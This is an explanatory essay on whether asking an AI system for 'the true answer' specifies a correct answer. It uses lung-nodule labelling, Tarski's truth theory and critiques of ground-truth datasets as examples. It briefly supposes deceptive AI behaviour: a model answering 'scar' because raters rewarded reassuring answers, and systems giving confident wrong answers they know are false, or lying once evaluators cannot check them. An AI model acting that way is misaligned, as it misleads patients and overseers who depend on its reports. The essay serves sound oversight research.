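# Does asking for the true answer specify what a correct answer is?

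## What it means to specify an answer and to check one

Developers of AI systems need a standard of success because they train a system by rewarding some answers over others and test it by counting how many of its answers are right. For a sum or a date in history, somebody can find the right answer in advance. This is harder when the overseer, meaning the person or institution that sets the target and judges the system's answers, wants help with a question that no available human can answer. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk to researchers on AI alignment, uses the example of a new disease. People would like to ask a language model which molecules are worth exploring as drugs, and a model might plausibly pull the relevant information together better than any human. Bowman adds that an unreliable reply is pretty useless. The overseer still has to say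 what would count as a good answer, even though nobody has a list of the right molecules to check the reply against.

That request combines two tasks that are easily confused. A *specification* states what would make an answer correct, whether or not anyone can tell which answer that is. *Verification* means finding out whether a given answer meets the specification. For the new disease, "a molecule that cures patients without doing them serious harm" is at least a candidate for a one-line specification, but verifying that a particular molecule meets it would take laboratory work and then years of trials. Conversely, a school can check every essay against a word limit without ever having said what a good essay is.

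An answer is *true* when it describes things as they are. For example, "The tumour is malignant" is true if and only if the tumour is malignant. Philosophers call the general pattern the T-schema. A *correct* answer meets all the requirements of the task, and truth may be only one of them. If a doctor asks whether a tumour is malignant, a true reply that the scan shows a growth in the right lung does not answer the question.

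Developers usually train a model on concrete examples rather than on a sentence about truth. They attach a *label* (the recorded verdict) to each example and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. A *rater* is the person or system that assigns the labels or scores the model's answers. The *operational criterion* is the rule or habit the rater follows in doing so. It may be written in a manual or exist only in the rater's practice, and it may differ from the specification the overseer had in mind.

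Machine-learning researchers call the labels they treat as true in training and testing the *ground truth*. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing, where one definition is information measured directly at ground level rather than interpreted from data collected at a distance. In machine learning, a ground truth can be much less direct. *Position* describes a widely used mushroom dataset whose labels, edible or poisonous, derive from a field guide. The poisonous class also includes mushrooms of unknown edibility, and the dataset no longer shows which ones they are. "Poisonous" in that dataset therefore means "poisonous or of unknown edibility", which is a sensible criterion for deciding what to eat but a bad one for studying toxicity.

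### Is the tumour on this scan malignant?

The same distinctions arise in medical imaging, where the stakes are higher. One example is the question "Is the tumour on this scan malignant?", asked about a computed tomography (CT) scan that shows a nodule, or small growth, in someone's lung.

A malignant tumour is one whose cells can invade nearby tissue and spread. Unless this tumour is a borderline case, its cells either can do this or cannot, regardless of what anyone has concluded from the picture.

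A radiologist's reading is a judgement about that fact. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT cases, radiologists scored each nodule of 3 mm or more on a five-step scale. In the wording given in *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans*, 1 means "highly unlikely for cancer", 3 means "indeterminate likelihood" and 5 means "highly suspicious for cancer".

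A written rule replaces the judgement with a measurement. Under the British Thoracic Society's guidelines, doctors can disregard a solid nodule smaller than 80 cubic millimetres, or less than 5 mm across where software cannot measure the volume reliably. If the nodule is at least 300 cubic millimetres or 8 mm across, they calculate the patient's risk of cancer and investigate further if it is 10% or more. Creamer, Horst and colleagues (2025) tested these guidelines on a large screening programme in *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules*.

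Suppose the nodule measures 14 mm and the radiologist gives it a 5. The calculated risk is well above 10%, so the rule calls for further investigation, and a pathologist finds cancer in the tissue. The fact, the reading and the rule agree in this case, so an overseer who had never distinguished them would make no error as a result.

Now suppose the nodule measures 4 mm. The radiologist can't tell much from such a small shadow and gives it a 3. The rule allows the doctor to ignore it. But the nodule is an early cancer, as a biopsy will show once it has grown. An AI system that looks at the first scan could answer "malignant", "indeterminate" or "no follow-up needed", and each is right by one of the standards. Which answer the overseer should reward depends on what they wanted to know.

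Small cancers of this sort are uncommon but do occur. Creamer and colleagues followed 11,355 participants in SUMMIT, a British lung screening study, for at least three years. Of the 5,929 who had a solid nodule on their first scan, 228 had a malignant one. Cancer was found in 15 of the 1,421 participants whose nodule was smaller than 5 mm, and in 177 of the 1,855 whose nodule was 8 mm or larger. A rater who called every nodule in the larger group malignant would therefore be wrong about nine times in ten. The American NLST study used an older, cruder rule that counted any nodule of 4 mm or more as a positive scan. *Early Detection of Lung Cancer* reports that 96.4% of that study's positive results were false alarms.

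The thresholds still worked well for their purpose, which is to decide who needs another scan. Participants with a nodule under 5 mm had a cancer risk of about 1%, which Creamer and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from the risk of people with no nodule. But such a rule does not define malignancy. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* makes the same point about Lung-RADS, the scheme used by American screening programmes, noting that it sorts patients into categories for management and does not estimate their true risk of cancer. European guidance sets the lower limit at 100 cubic millimetres and the British guidelines set it at 80. In SUMMIT, 427 participants fell between the two limits, and 4 of them had cancer. Switching from one limit to the other would change the classification of all 427 without changing which of them had cancer.

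Whether a nodule is malignant also has to be established by some method before it can be recorded in a dataset. Creamer and colleagues counted a nodule as malignant when tissue analysis confirmed it, or when a team of specialists agreed on the diagnosis in patients for whom an invasive test was unsuitable or unwelcome. They counted a nodule as benign if it disappeared, stayed stable for two years, or turned out harmless on investigation. For participants who missed the final visit, they relied on the absence of a lung cancer diagnosis in the national registries three years after the first scan. These methods are much better than a single look at one scan, but some of them could in principle miss a very slow-growing cancer. LIDC-IDRI often lacks even this much verification. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the collection, has diagnostic data for only a limited set of cases, and it allows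 "unknown" as an entry for how the diagnosis was reached.

Two datasets can therefore use the word "malignant" for different things. Guo, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy*, trained a model on LUNA25, where "malignant" means that tissue analysis confirmed cancer and "benign" means that the nodule stayed stable over years of follow-up. They then tested the model on LIDC-IDRI, where they counted a nodule as malignant if the median score from at least three radiologists was 4 or more and as benign if it was 2 or less, and excluded nodules in between from the scoring. The 4 mm cancer with a median reading of 3 would count as malignant in LUNA25 but be excluded from the scoring on LIDC-IDRI.

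Guo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant nodule above a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their model scored 0.89 on held-out LUNA25 cases and 0.70 on LIDC-IDRI. As they point out, the two collections differ in their scans as well as their labels, so nobody can say how much of the drop comes from the change in what "malignant" means. The lower score partly measures disagreement with radiologists, who may themselves be wrong, so it isn't simply a measure of how often the model misjudges tumours.

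The choice of standard also limits what a comparison can show. LUNA25's *Reader Study* reports that 75 readers worked through 300 cases and gave each nodule a malignancy score from 0 to 100. Radboudumc, the Dutch medical centre that led the challenge, announced the result in a news item titled *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists*. The result is meaningful because the standard was whether each nodule turned out to be cancerous. If the organisers had used the radiologists' consensus as the answer key, a system could at best have matched that consensus.

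### Truthful and honest answers

Being truthful means saying what is true, while being honest means saying what one believes to be true. The difference matters for an AI system, although people mostly treat the two as one virtue and they often coincide in everyday life.

A system that mistakes the 4 mm cancer for a harmless scar, and says so, is honest, but its answer is false. Another system detects signs of cancer but still answers "scar" because its raters have tended to reward reassuring answers. Its answer is also false, and it is dishonest. A third system could mistake the nodule for a scar but answer "malignant" for some other reason, which would be dishonest even though the answer is true.

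The field's usual definitions follow this pattern. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. *Representation Engineering* (2023) notes that a false answer can come from a lack of capability or from dishonesty, and that comparing answers only with the facts does not show which. The remedies differ, because the system that mistook the cancer for a scar needs better training in reading scans, while the one that hid what it had found may already read them well.

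Whether an AI system has beliefs in any ordinary sense is a separate question. Researchers who use the word generally mean something more limited, such as what the system internally assesses as true. Even these assessments are often hard to identify, though *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, can sometimes do so. Where they cannot, it calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". An overseer can then still say what an honest answer would be, but has no way to find out whether the system gave one.

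### Scalable oversight and the disputed claim

Research on this predicament is called *scalable oversight*, and it covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the overseer cannot judge unaided. Bowman wants a method that lets people use language models to "reliably, correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer". The method may leave some questions unanswered, but people must be able to trust the answers it gives. He also wants that trust to rest on human supervision, so that whenever people rely on an answer, a human has fully understood why it is correct. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give an earlier, broader definition, which covers supervising systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task requires. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach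 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the difficulty grows with the gap in ability. Among the failures they want to prevent is a system giving confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. Most proposals use AI to help with the checking, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or by splitting a hard task into parts that a person can assess.

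These methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether the main proposals work at all for loosely defined research tasks, which even experts struggle to grade.

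Bowman's statement of the aim includes the word "correctly", which he treats as clear enough to build on for factual questions, and he focuses on supervision. A related line of work relies on truth more explicitly. It trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the strong model will generalise well beyond them. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about that work, describes training a model on questions that humans can answer so that it extends the concept "truth" to questions they cannot. If this is a fair way to set the target, an overseer who knows nothing about tumours, or about molecules for a new disease, can still specify exactly what would count as a right answer.

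The disputed claim is that asking for the true answer specifies the correct answer in every field, so that only verification remains. Some critics reply that the labels used in practice record the criterion a rater applied, and that this criterion is the system's target, whatever the overseer meant. Others hold that a target doesn't specify anything if nobody can apply it. Still others accept truth as a target but deny that it is enough, because many tasks have requirements that a true answer can fail to meet.

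## The argument that asking for the true answer fixes the target

The argument that an overseer who asks for the true answer has already specified the correct one runs as follows.

1. A question determines, for each candidate answer, the condition under which that answer is true.
2. The T-schema states this condition: the answer "p" is true if and only if p.
3. The instruction "give the true answer" therefore picks out the right answers in every field.
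4. An overseer who doesn't know the answer lacks only the knowledge of which condition holds.
5. Finding out which condition holds is verification, so only verification remains.

This argument is a reconstruction. Bowman doesn't claim that specifying a correct answer is trivial, and neither does *Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans and colleagues, which discusses truth as a standard for AI at length. But logicians and philosophers have worked out most of the steps in detail, and it is fairly clear which are solid. The weakest point as written is the word "right" in step 3, which assumes that the task requires only truth.

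### What a question determines

Step 1 has a formal version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a theory that Groenendijk and Stokhof published in 1984, in which the meaning of a question is a function from possible worlds to answers. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and the function assigns each world the answer that is true and complete there. For example, if the question is "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" and only Paul and Nina come in a given world, the function returns "Only Paul and Nina are coming" for that world. The complete answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

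On this theory, someone who understands the question but hasn't heard from the guests already knows the whole function, but not which world they are in. This is very close to the distinction between specification and verification, though linguists and philosophers developed the theory to explain how questions work, without AI supervision in mind. The question "Is the tumour malignant?" sorts the worlds into two groups, and a biopsy helps the overseer find out which group contains the actual world.

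The theory has some awkward cases. Suppose somebody asks "If Ann is coming to dinner, will Bill come as well?" and both are in fact coming. The complete true answer could be that both are coming, or only that Bill is coming if Ann is, and it isn't intuitively clear which. Questions can also presuppose something false. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" has a true answer only if the country had exactly one president that year.

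Theorists disagree about what counts as an answer. Most would reject "Someone over three inches tall was the President" as an answer to the question of who was President, but the philosopher David Braun accepts it as a correct one. An overseer who asks for something true could get a reply like this, so the instruction has to mean "give the complete true answer". This is a small fix when the question has a clear set of candidate answers. Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem because they don't select a single function.

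### Tarski's T-schema

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski published his main work on truth in Polish in 1933, and a German translation followed in 1935, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave a more accessible account in English. He wanted to capture Aristotle's idea that to say of what is that it is, is true. He found phrases such as "agreement with reality" too imprecise, so he asked what any satisfactory definition of truth would have to imply. His answer was every sentence of the form

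X is true if, and only if, p

where p stands for a sentence and X for a name of that sentence. The standard example is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This looks empty because the same words appear twice, but the left side is about a sentence and the right side is about snow. The difference is easier to see with a foreign sentence: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

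Tarski regarded each instance of the schema as only a partial definition of truth, which explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. He required a general definition to imply every instance, and he showed how to construct one for formal languages. Such a definition first specifies which objects satisfy simple expressions such as "x is white", then gives rules for compound ones. For instance, a number satisfies "x is even or x is prime" when it satisfies at least one half. A full sentence has no free variables, so either every object satisfies it or none does. The sentence is true if every object satisfies it.

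Any two definitions that pass Tarski's test must apply "true" to exactly the same sentences. If both make X true just when p, they can't disagree about X. So once the language is fixed, an overseer can't pick the wrong standard of truth, because there are no rival standards to pick from. By contrast, choosing between the 80 and 100 cubic millimetre limits for lung nodules is a choice between different standards.

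Tarski also kept truth apart from evidence. His definition implies only that anyone who asserts that snow is white must be ready to assert that the sentence "snow is white" is true, and it leaves open when either assertion is justified. Critics complained that such a definition gives no general criterion for recognising true sentences. Tarski agreed, and thought it "perfectly just" to add that nobody would ever find one, but he replied that many respectable notions in logic, mathematics and theoretical physics are in the same position. A defender of the argument can give the same reply, but Tarski's logic doesn't settle the further dispute over whether a condition counts as a specification when there is no general criterion for telling what meets it.

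### Why the specification looks trivial

Deflationists about truth hold that the instances of the T-schema, or of something very like it, capture everything significant there is to say about truth. Tarski wasn't a deflationist, because he allowed that there might be more to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) traces the view through several philosophers. Frank Ramsey argued in 1927 that saying it is true that Caesar was murdered adds nothing to saying that Caesar was murdered. In 1970, W. V. O. Quine described the word "true" as a device for removing quotation marks: "By calling the sentence true, we call snow white." Paul Horwich developed the position into a theory he calls minimalism, whose axioms are the instances of the schema, applied to propositions (what sentences express) instead of to sentences. He accepts that truth is a property but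 denies that it has an underlying nature to discover.

Deflationists say that languages have the word "true", even though it adds so little, because people need it to generalise. Suppose Jones trusts Smith completely. Jones believes that if Smith says birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and likewise for anything else Smith might say. The only convenient way to express all of this at once in English is "Everything Smith says is true".

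"Give the true answer" works in the same way. The overseer doesn't know what the system will answer, so they can't state their demand in terms of a particular sentence. Without the word "true" they would have to write an endless list: answer that the tumour is malignant only if it is malignant, answer that it is benign only if it is benign, answer that the molecule cures the disease only if it does, and so on for every subject. In symbols, for every p, if the system answers that p, then p. Each entry is about the subject of the question, such as a tumour or a molecule, and doesn't mention truth. The specification looks trivial because "true" stands in for this list, and the overseer needs no theory of truth to write any entry on it.

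*Truthful AI* formally defines a system as truthful if every statement it makes is true. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that never says anything satisfies this definition. To get useful answers, the overseer must also want the system to state the truth when asked. The paper compares these two demands to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound method proves only truths and a complete one proves all of them. The instruction "give the true answer" has to include both demands.

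But this triviality limits how much the instruction specifies. Deflationists often compare "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" with "The earth revolves around the sun". The first is true because of Venezuelan political history and the second because of the physics of the solar system, and the two explanations have nothing in common. So the instruction applies in every field only because it takes all its content from the question. It is exactly as clear as the words in the question, and it may give little help to an overseer who doesn't understand them.

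### Other theories of truth

Correspondence theorists think that truth has a nature, which is a relation to reality. In Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* treats as classic, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. Correspondence theorists need to explain what facts are and what it takes to correspond to one, and they have given many different explanations.

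The argument still holds under this change of theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deflationism, deflationism's rivals accept that the schema captures something about truth and deny only that it captures everything. The argument requires only that the individual instances hold, so it doesn't matter to an overseer whether they have a deeper explanation. A correspondence theorist and a deflationist who ask about the same tumour want the system to answer "malignant" in exactly the same circumstances. Tarski reported a survey consistent with this, in which only 15% of the people questioned agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, but 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

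The argument is weaker if truth depends on inquiry. Suppose a true statement is one that investigators would accept at the ideal limit of their investigations. The overseer still has a target, even if nobody today can identify it. But the target now refers to an idealised form of checking, so it is misleading to describe verification as a separate problem that remains once the target is specified.

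### Goldbach's conjecture and the position of Neptune

In mathematics, a question can have a fixed target even when its answer is unknown. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that, in modern terms, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5, and 28 is 11 + 17. Mathematicians neither proved the conjecture nor found an exception for more than 250 years. Throughout that time, anyone who knew what a prime was could say what would make "yes" or "no" the true answer. A single even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would make it "no".

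A true answer need not be provable. Tarski notes that in any mathematical discipline beyond the most elementary, some true sentences have no proof within that discipline. Goldbach's conjecture could in principle be one of them. If the usual axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it, then it is true, because any exception would be a particular even number, and a proof from the axioms could refute the conjecture by checking all the pairs of primes smaller than that number. An overseer who rewarded only provable answers would therefore have set a different target from the one they asked for.

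Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use an example from astronomy. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers noticed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, inferred that another planet was causing them, and calculated where it should be. In September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle found it with a telescope, about 1 degree from the calculated position. Until then Neptune's position was a latent variable, a fact about the world that the people asking could not observe directly.

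Before Galle looked, a correct answer to "Where is the planet that disturbs Uranus?" had to give the planet's actual position, although nobody yet knew what that position was. The astronomers' best calculation was off by about the width of two full moons, and a system trained to reproduce it would have reproduced the error. The calculation and the position were therefore different targets, even though the calculation was an excellent guide to the position. The question also assumed that the planet existed. If it hadn't, the only true reply would have been to correct that assumption.

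Friedl and colleagues build the idea of a fixed target into their mathematical model. A question names a variable, and an answer reports a value for it, whether or not the developers can observe that variable. But the model also includes a restriction that the argument leaves out, which is that the developers' feedback during training can't depend directly on a variable they can't observe. In the summer of 1846, an overseer could have stated the target precisely but had no way to reward a system for hitting it. The overseer could have rewarded agreement with the calculation instead, or waited for Galle's observation.

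### "True" compared with "helpful" and "good"

Asking for the most helpful answer leaves far more open than asking for the true one. Whether "The tumour is malignant" is true depends on the tumour, but whether it is helpful also depends on the person who hears it, including what they want, what they already know and what they will do next. An overseer can replace "'The tumour is malignant' is true" with "The tumour is malignant", but no schema allows the same replacement for "helpful".

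The 4 mm nodule in the earlier example is in fact an early cancer. "No follow-up needed" might be helpful to a screening programme that has to limit unnecessary scans. An anxious patient might also want to hear it today, but a year later wish they had been told something else. Two overseers could agree on every fact about the nodule and still disagree about which reply was most helpful, because they disagree about whose preferences count. They could disagree about which reply was "good" for the same reason, but neither disagreement would affect whether the nodule is malignant.

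Evans and colleagues found a similar difference when they tried to write standards. *Truthful AI* tentatively suggests that truthfulness may be "a clearer and narrower objective than alignment", which it describes as building systems motivated to help a person achieve their goals. Evans and colleagues also decided against a standard of avoiding *damaging* falsehoods, because a judge would have to trace a statement's effects well beyond the statement itself. They would like systems to be truthful in a broad sense, which includes not misleading people with true statements, being clear and informative, and being open about the limits of their knowledge. But they consider this broad notion too vague for a precise standard, so they settle on the narrow aim of not stating falsehoods.

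Asking for the true answer loses its advantage when the question itself contains an evaluative word. "Surgery is the best treatment for this patient" is true if and only if surgery is the best treatment for this patient, so asking for the true answer does not settle any open question about what counts as "best."

### What the liar paradox costs the argument

The claim that the instruction covers *every* field also faces a logical objection. Let s be the sentence "s is not true". The T-schema, on which the argument rests, then implies that s is true if and only if s is not true, which is a contradiction.

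Tarski traced the contradiction to the assumptions that ordinary logic holds and that the language can name its own sentences and apply "true" to them, with every instance of the schema assertible. He kept the logic and gave up the second assumption. He defined truth for one language (the object language) in a second, logically stronger language (the metalanguage), which can express everything the first can and also talk about its sentences. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a still stronger language, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, the same contradiction arises whenever a language has enough resources to talk about its own semantics.

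The undefinability theorem makes this exact for arithmetic. Logicians can assign a number to each sentence of arithmetic, so formulas about numbers can indirectly describe sentences of arithmetic. Suppose some arithmetical formula True(x) held of exactly the numbers assigned to true sentences. A standard construction then produces a sentence L, with number n, that is equivalent to "not True(n)". By the T-schema, True(n) holds if and only if L does, so True(n) holds if and only if it doesn't. This is impossible, so no such formula exists.

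This barely weakens the argument for ordinary questions. Tarski observed that the languages scientists use don't need to contain a truth predicate for their own sentences, and a claim about a tumour or a planet doesn't mention its own truth. Goldbach's conjecture is also unaffected, because the theorem rules out a single arithmetical definition covering all the truths of arithmetic, not a clear truth condition for a particular conjecture. Users sometimes ask an AI system about its own statements, and *Truthful AI* recommends doing so, for example by asking whether a knowledgeable third party would think the system had been misleading. But such a question is about the system's earlier statements, which were themselves about subjects like tumours or planets.

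The defender can't apply step 3 to literally every question, because neither "yes" nor "no" is a true answer to "Is 'no' the true answer to this question?" A precise restriction is difficult to state for English because, as Tarski pointed out, everyday languages have no exactly specified structure and a definition of truth for them can only be approximate. A reasonable version of step 3 would cover all questions whose candidate answers don't depend on their own truth. Horwich similarly leaves paradoxical instances of the schema out of his axioms.

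The theorem also rules out a computer program that sorts all the sentences of arithmetic into true and false. A formula of arithmetic could describe what such a program does, and that formula would define arithmetical truth, which the theorem shows is impossible. So even in arithmetic, where the truth conditions are as clear as they ever get, an overseer can't have an automatic checker that works for every question.

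### How close *Truthful AI* comes

Evans and colleagues begin from a position very close to this argument. In a footnote to *Truthful AI*, they adopt what they call a minimal, common-sense view of truth, on which the statement "S" is true if and only if S. They say this is enough for their purposes whichever philosophical theory is right. They also want AI systems to keep telling the truth when people can no longer judge it, a situation they compare to that of a hunter-gatherer who has to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

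However, the standard they propose is to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Avoiding falsehood itself, they write, is "not quite the right thing to specify standards around", because people often don't know what is false. The standard refers to likelihood because the people enforcing it can't always tell what is false, and to what a system could feasibly have recognised because the system can't always tell either. To judge negligence, an evaluator would consider what information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the topic, and what standards of evidence are appropriate to the field.

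This standard doesn't always match the truth. A system that calls the 4 mm cancer benign has said something false, but it hasn't been negligent if no current system could have seen the cancer in that scan. Another system might flatly declare a nodule malignant on very thin evidence and turn out to be right, and its answer could still count as a negligent falsehood. For cases like the second, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could reverse the penalty if the statement later proved true. That suggestion makes sense only if truth remains the aim and the negligence standard is a workable substitute for it.

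The proposal by Evans and colleagues differs from the argument partly because they are designing rules under which somebody might face a sanction, and it would be unfair to penalise a developer for an error that no system could have avoided. An overseer choosing a training target needn't worry about fairness to the system, but evaluators' ignorance of the truth is as much a problem in training as in regulation. Where evaluators can't settle a question, such as how minimum wage laws affect employment, Evans and colleagues would treat overconfident claims as negligent and permit suitably hedged ones. That usefully rewards a system for expressing appropriate doubt, but it doesn't reward the true answer over a false one expressed with the same doubt.

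They acknowledge that the approach has a problem once a system understands a topic better than its evaluators. If the system makes a claim that the evaluators can't verify, they can penalise it, in which case users lose the benefit of what the system knows, or assume it is correct, in which case the system is free to lie.

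## The argument that labels record the rater's criteria

Asking for the true answer takes one sentence, but training works through labels. In the standard method, supervised learning, developers adjust the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels:

loss = the average, over all examples, of the mismatch between f(x) and y

Here x is an input such as a scan, f(x) is the model's output for it, and y is the label. The formula has no term for whether the tumour was malignant. If a clerk changes a label from "malignant" to "benign" by mistake, training will push the model towards "benign" on that scan, even though the tumour hasn't changed. If a benign tumour had instead been malignant and the rater had still written "benign", training would have been the same.

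Critics of the truth argument can make a strong case that labels record the rater's criteria. The facts affect training only through the labels, and somebody produced each label by following a rule, written or habitual. So the developers reward outputs that match the results of applying that rule, whatever they call their target. The same applies to testing, where "95% accurate" means 95% of the outputs matched the labels.

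Much of the evidence comes from Högberg and colleagues, who argue that every ground truth is a human construction and not an objective truth. They sort labels by origin into direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus and synthetic data, and find human choices in all four.

### Four sources of labels

Even when an instrument does the recording, people decide what to measure and how to sort the results. One team of planetary scientists set out to catalogue all the fresh impact craters on Mars. They counted a crater as fresh only if they could put limits on when it had formed, which required an earlier image without the crater and a later one with it. A crater that formed last year in a place with no earlier image would therefore count as "not fresh", however new it looked.

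Another group trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing what the labels are for. Here the purpose was to choose a landing site for a rover, so mission planners would have to decide which distinctions mattered and how much accuracy they needed.

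Experts provide labels where the task requires training. In one project, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices, and the developers treated those regions as the true values. Experts disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may read the same image differently the second time. Later users can lose track of what the experts knew, as happened with the mushroom dataset that filed species of unknown edibility under "poisonous". Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many published results would have differed if the dataset had kept "unknown" as a third class.

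For everyday subjects, developers often rely on a crowd. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by confirming whether a picture showed a particular thing, and an image was included if enough of them agreed. Workers judging whether a remark is positive or negative may differ because of their culture or the ambiguity of the words, and a majority vote then hides a disagreement in which nobody made a mistake. The same problem arises with language models. One team trained a version of GPT-3 on feedback from 40 contractors, and warned that the contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect.

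The critics' argument also applies to synthetic data, even though whoever makes the data decides the answers. For example, researchers have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and models detect them. The researchers know where those nodules are, but they also decided what a nodule should look like, so a model could find every artificial one and still miss real cancers of an unusual shape. Other teams generate new cases and then ask experts to label them, which brings back all the problems of expert judgement.

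### Five AI tools in one hospital

Changing the labels can also change how good a tool appears to be. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes 11 months of fieldwork in the radiology department of a large American hospital, following 23 managers who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. Most of the managers were practising radiologists. All five tools came with impressive scores. The managers then ran pilot studies with labels from experts they had chosen themselves, and none of the tools met their expectations.

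| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions of the tumour | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
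| Reading mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one more | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Classifying breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Tissue analysis, or a diagnosis after a year of follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |

Most of the scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect. For the brain tumours, the developers used a similar measure of how much two outlines overlap.

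When the bone-age tool did badly, one manager wondered whether its developers had worked to a slightly different standard. This was plausible, because radiologists estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with the pictures in an atlas, and hospitals use different atlases. The managers changed a standard themselves for the chest tool when they relabelled cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal". This changed how many patients the tool moved up the queue, although the patients' hearts were the same size as before.

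Eventually the managers began to doubt their own labels. One said of the radiologists' readings, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" Another looked at how colleagues had outlined a brain tumour and accepted that the outline met the department's protocol, but suspected that the protocol wasn't a good standard.

This is good evidence that a reported score measures agreement with particular labellers, but weaker evidence that correctness is nothing more than such agreement. The hospital's patients and images also differed from the developers', so the labels may explain only part of the disappointing results. Some failures had nothing to do with standards. One manager said the brain tool's outline included half the scalp, which no protocol for outlining brain tumours would accept. For the two breast tools, the developers' labels came mostly from tissue or long follow-up, while the hospital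 relied mainly on one radiologist's opinion, so where a tool disagreed with the hospital's label, the tool may have been right.

The managers reached a similar view. One said that the mammogram tool had often been wrong, and so had the radiologist. That makes sense only if there is a fact about the patient that both can miss. Three of the five tools, those for brain tumours, bone age and chest X-rays, went forward to further exploration. One manager thought the brain tumour tool would improve on the hospital's existing way of measuring tumours even if it made some errors.

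### Could have been otherwise, or never true?

Högberg and colleagues establish that people could have labelled the same data differently, but that doesn't mean the labels are never true. A surveyor who records a hill as 100 metres high could have recorded it as 328 feet, or measured from the valley floor instead of from sea level. The surveyor chose the unit and the baseline, but the recorded height may still be correct.

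The two sets of Martian labels are related in much the same way. Suppose the 14 types included two kinds of sand ripple, and the 5 broader classes combined them as "sand". A fine label and a broad one can both be true of the same pixel, so the sets don't contradict each other. Merging classes can also raise a model's score without further training, because a model that confuses the two kinds of ripple is wrong under the fine labels but right under the broad ones. This may explain part of the rise from 74% to 92%.

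Similarly, "fresh" could mean "formed between two photographs", in which case the crater labels may all be true, or "formed recently", in which case some are false. Högberg and colleagues evidently mean the second when they write that "some genuinely fresh impacts" probably received the wrong label. But that criticism relies on a fact about when the crater formed, independent of the catalogue. Likewise, anyone who says that a harmless mushroom species was put in the poisonous class by mistake is relying on a fact about what happens to people who eat it.

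Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that datasets are the best available representations of natural facts. They answer that different steps and different people would have produced a different ground truth. The objector can accept this, because two surveyors using different units also produce different records of the same hill. They make a more radical claim when they discuss what labellers do. They prefer to say that people "construct" sense from data, because "making" sense can suggest that a truth already exists and only needs identifying. This claim is hard to reconcile with their point about the craters if they mean it for every label. It is more plausible for a label like "positive remark", where there may be nothing to get right apart from how people take the words.

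Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, note that "ground truth" generally means information known to be true from objective evidence. Many datasets may fall short of that standard, but that doesn't mean all their labels are false.

A defender of the truth argument can therefore account for most of these cases by treating the choice of categories as part of the question. "Is this crater less than ten years old?" and "Did this crater appear between two of our images?" are different questions, and each has a true answer. But somebody has to choose which question to ask, and the instruction to give the true answer doesn't help them choose.

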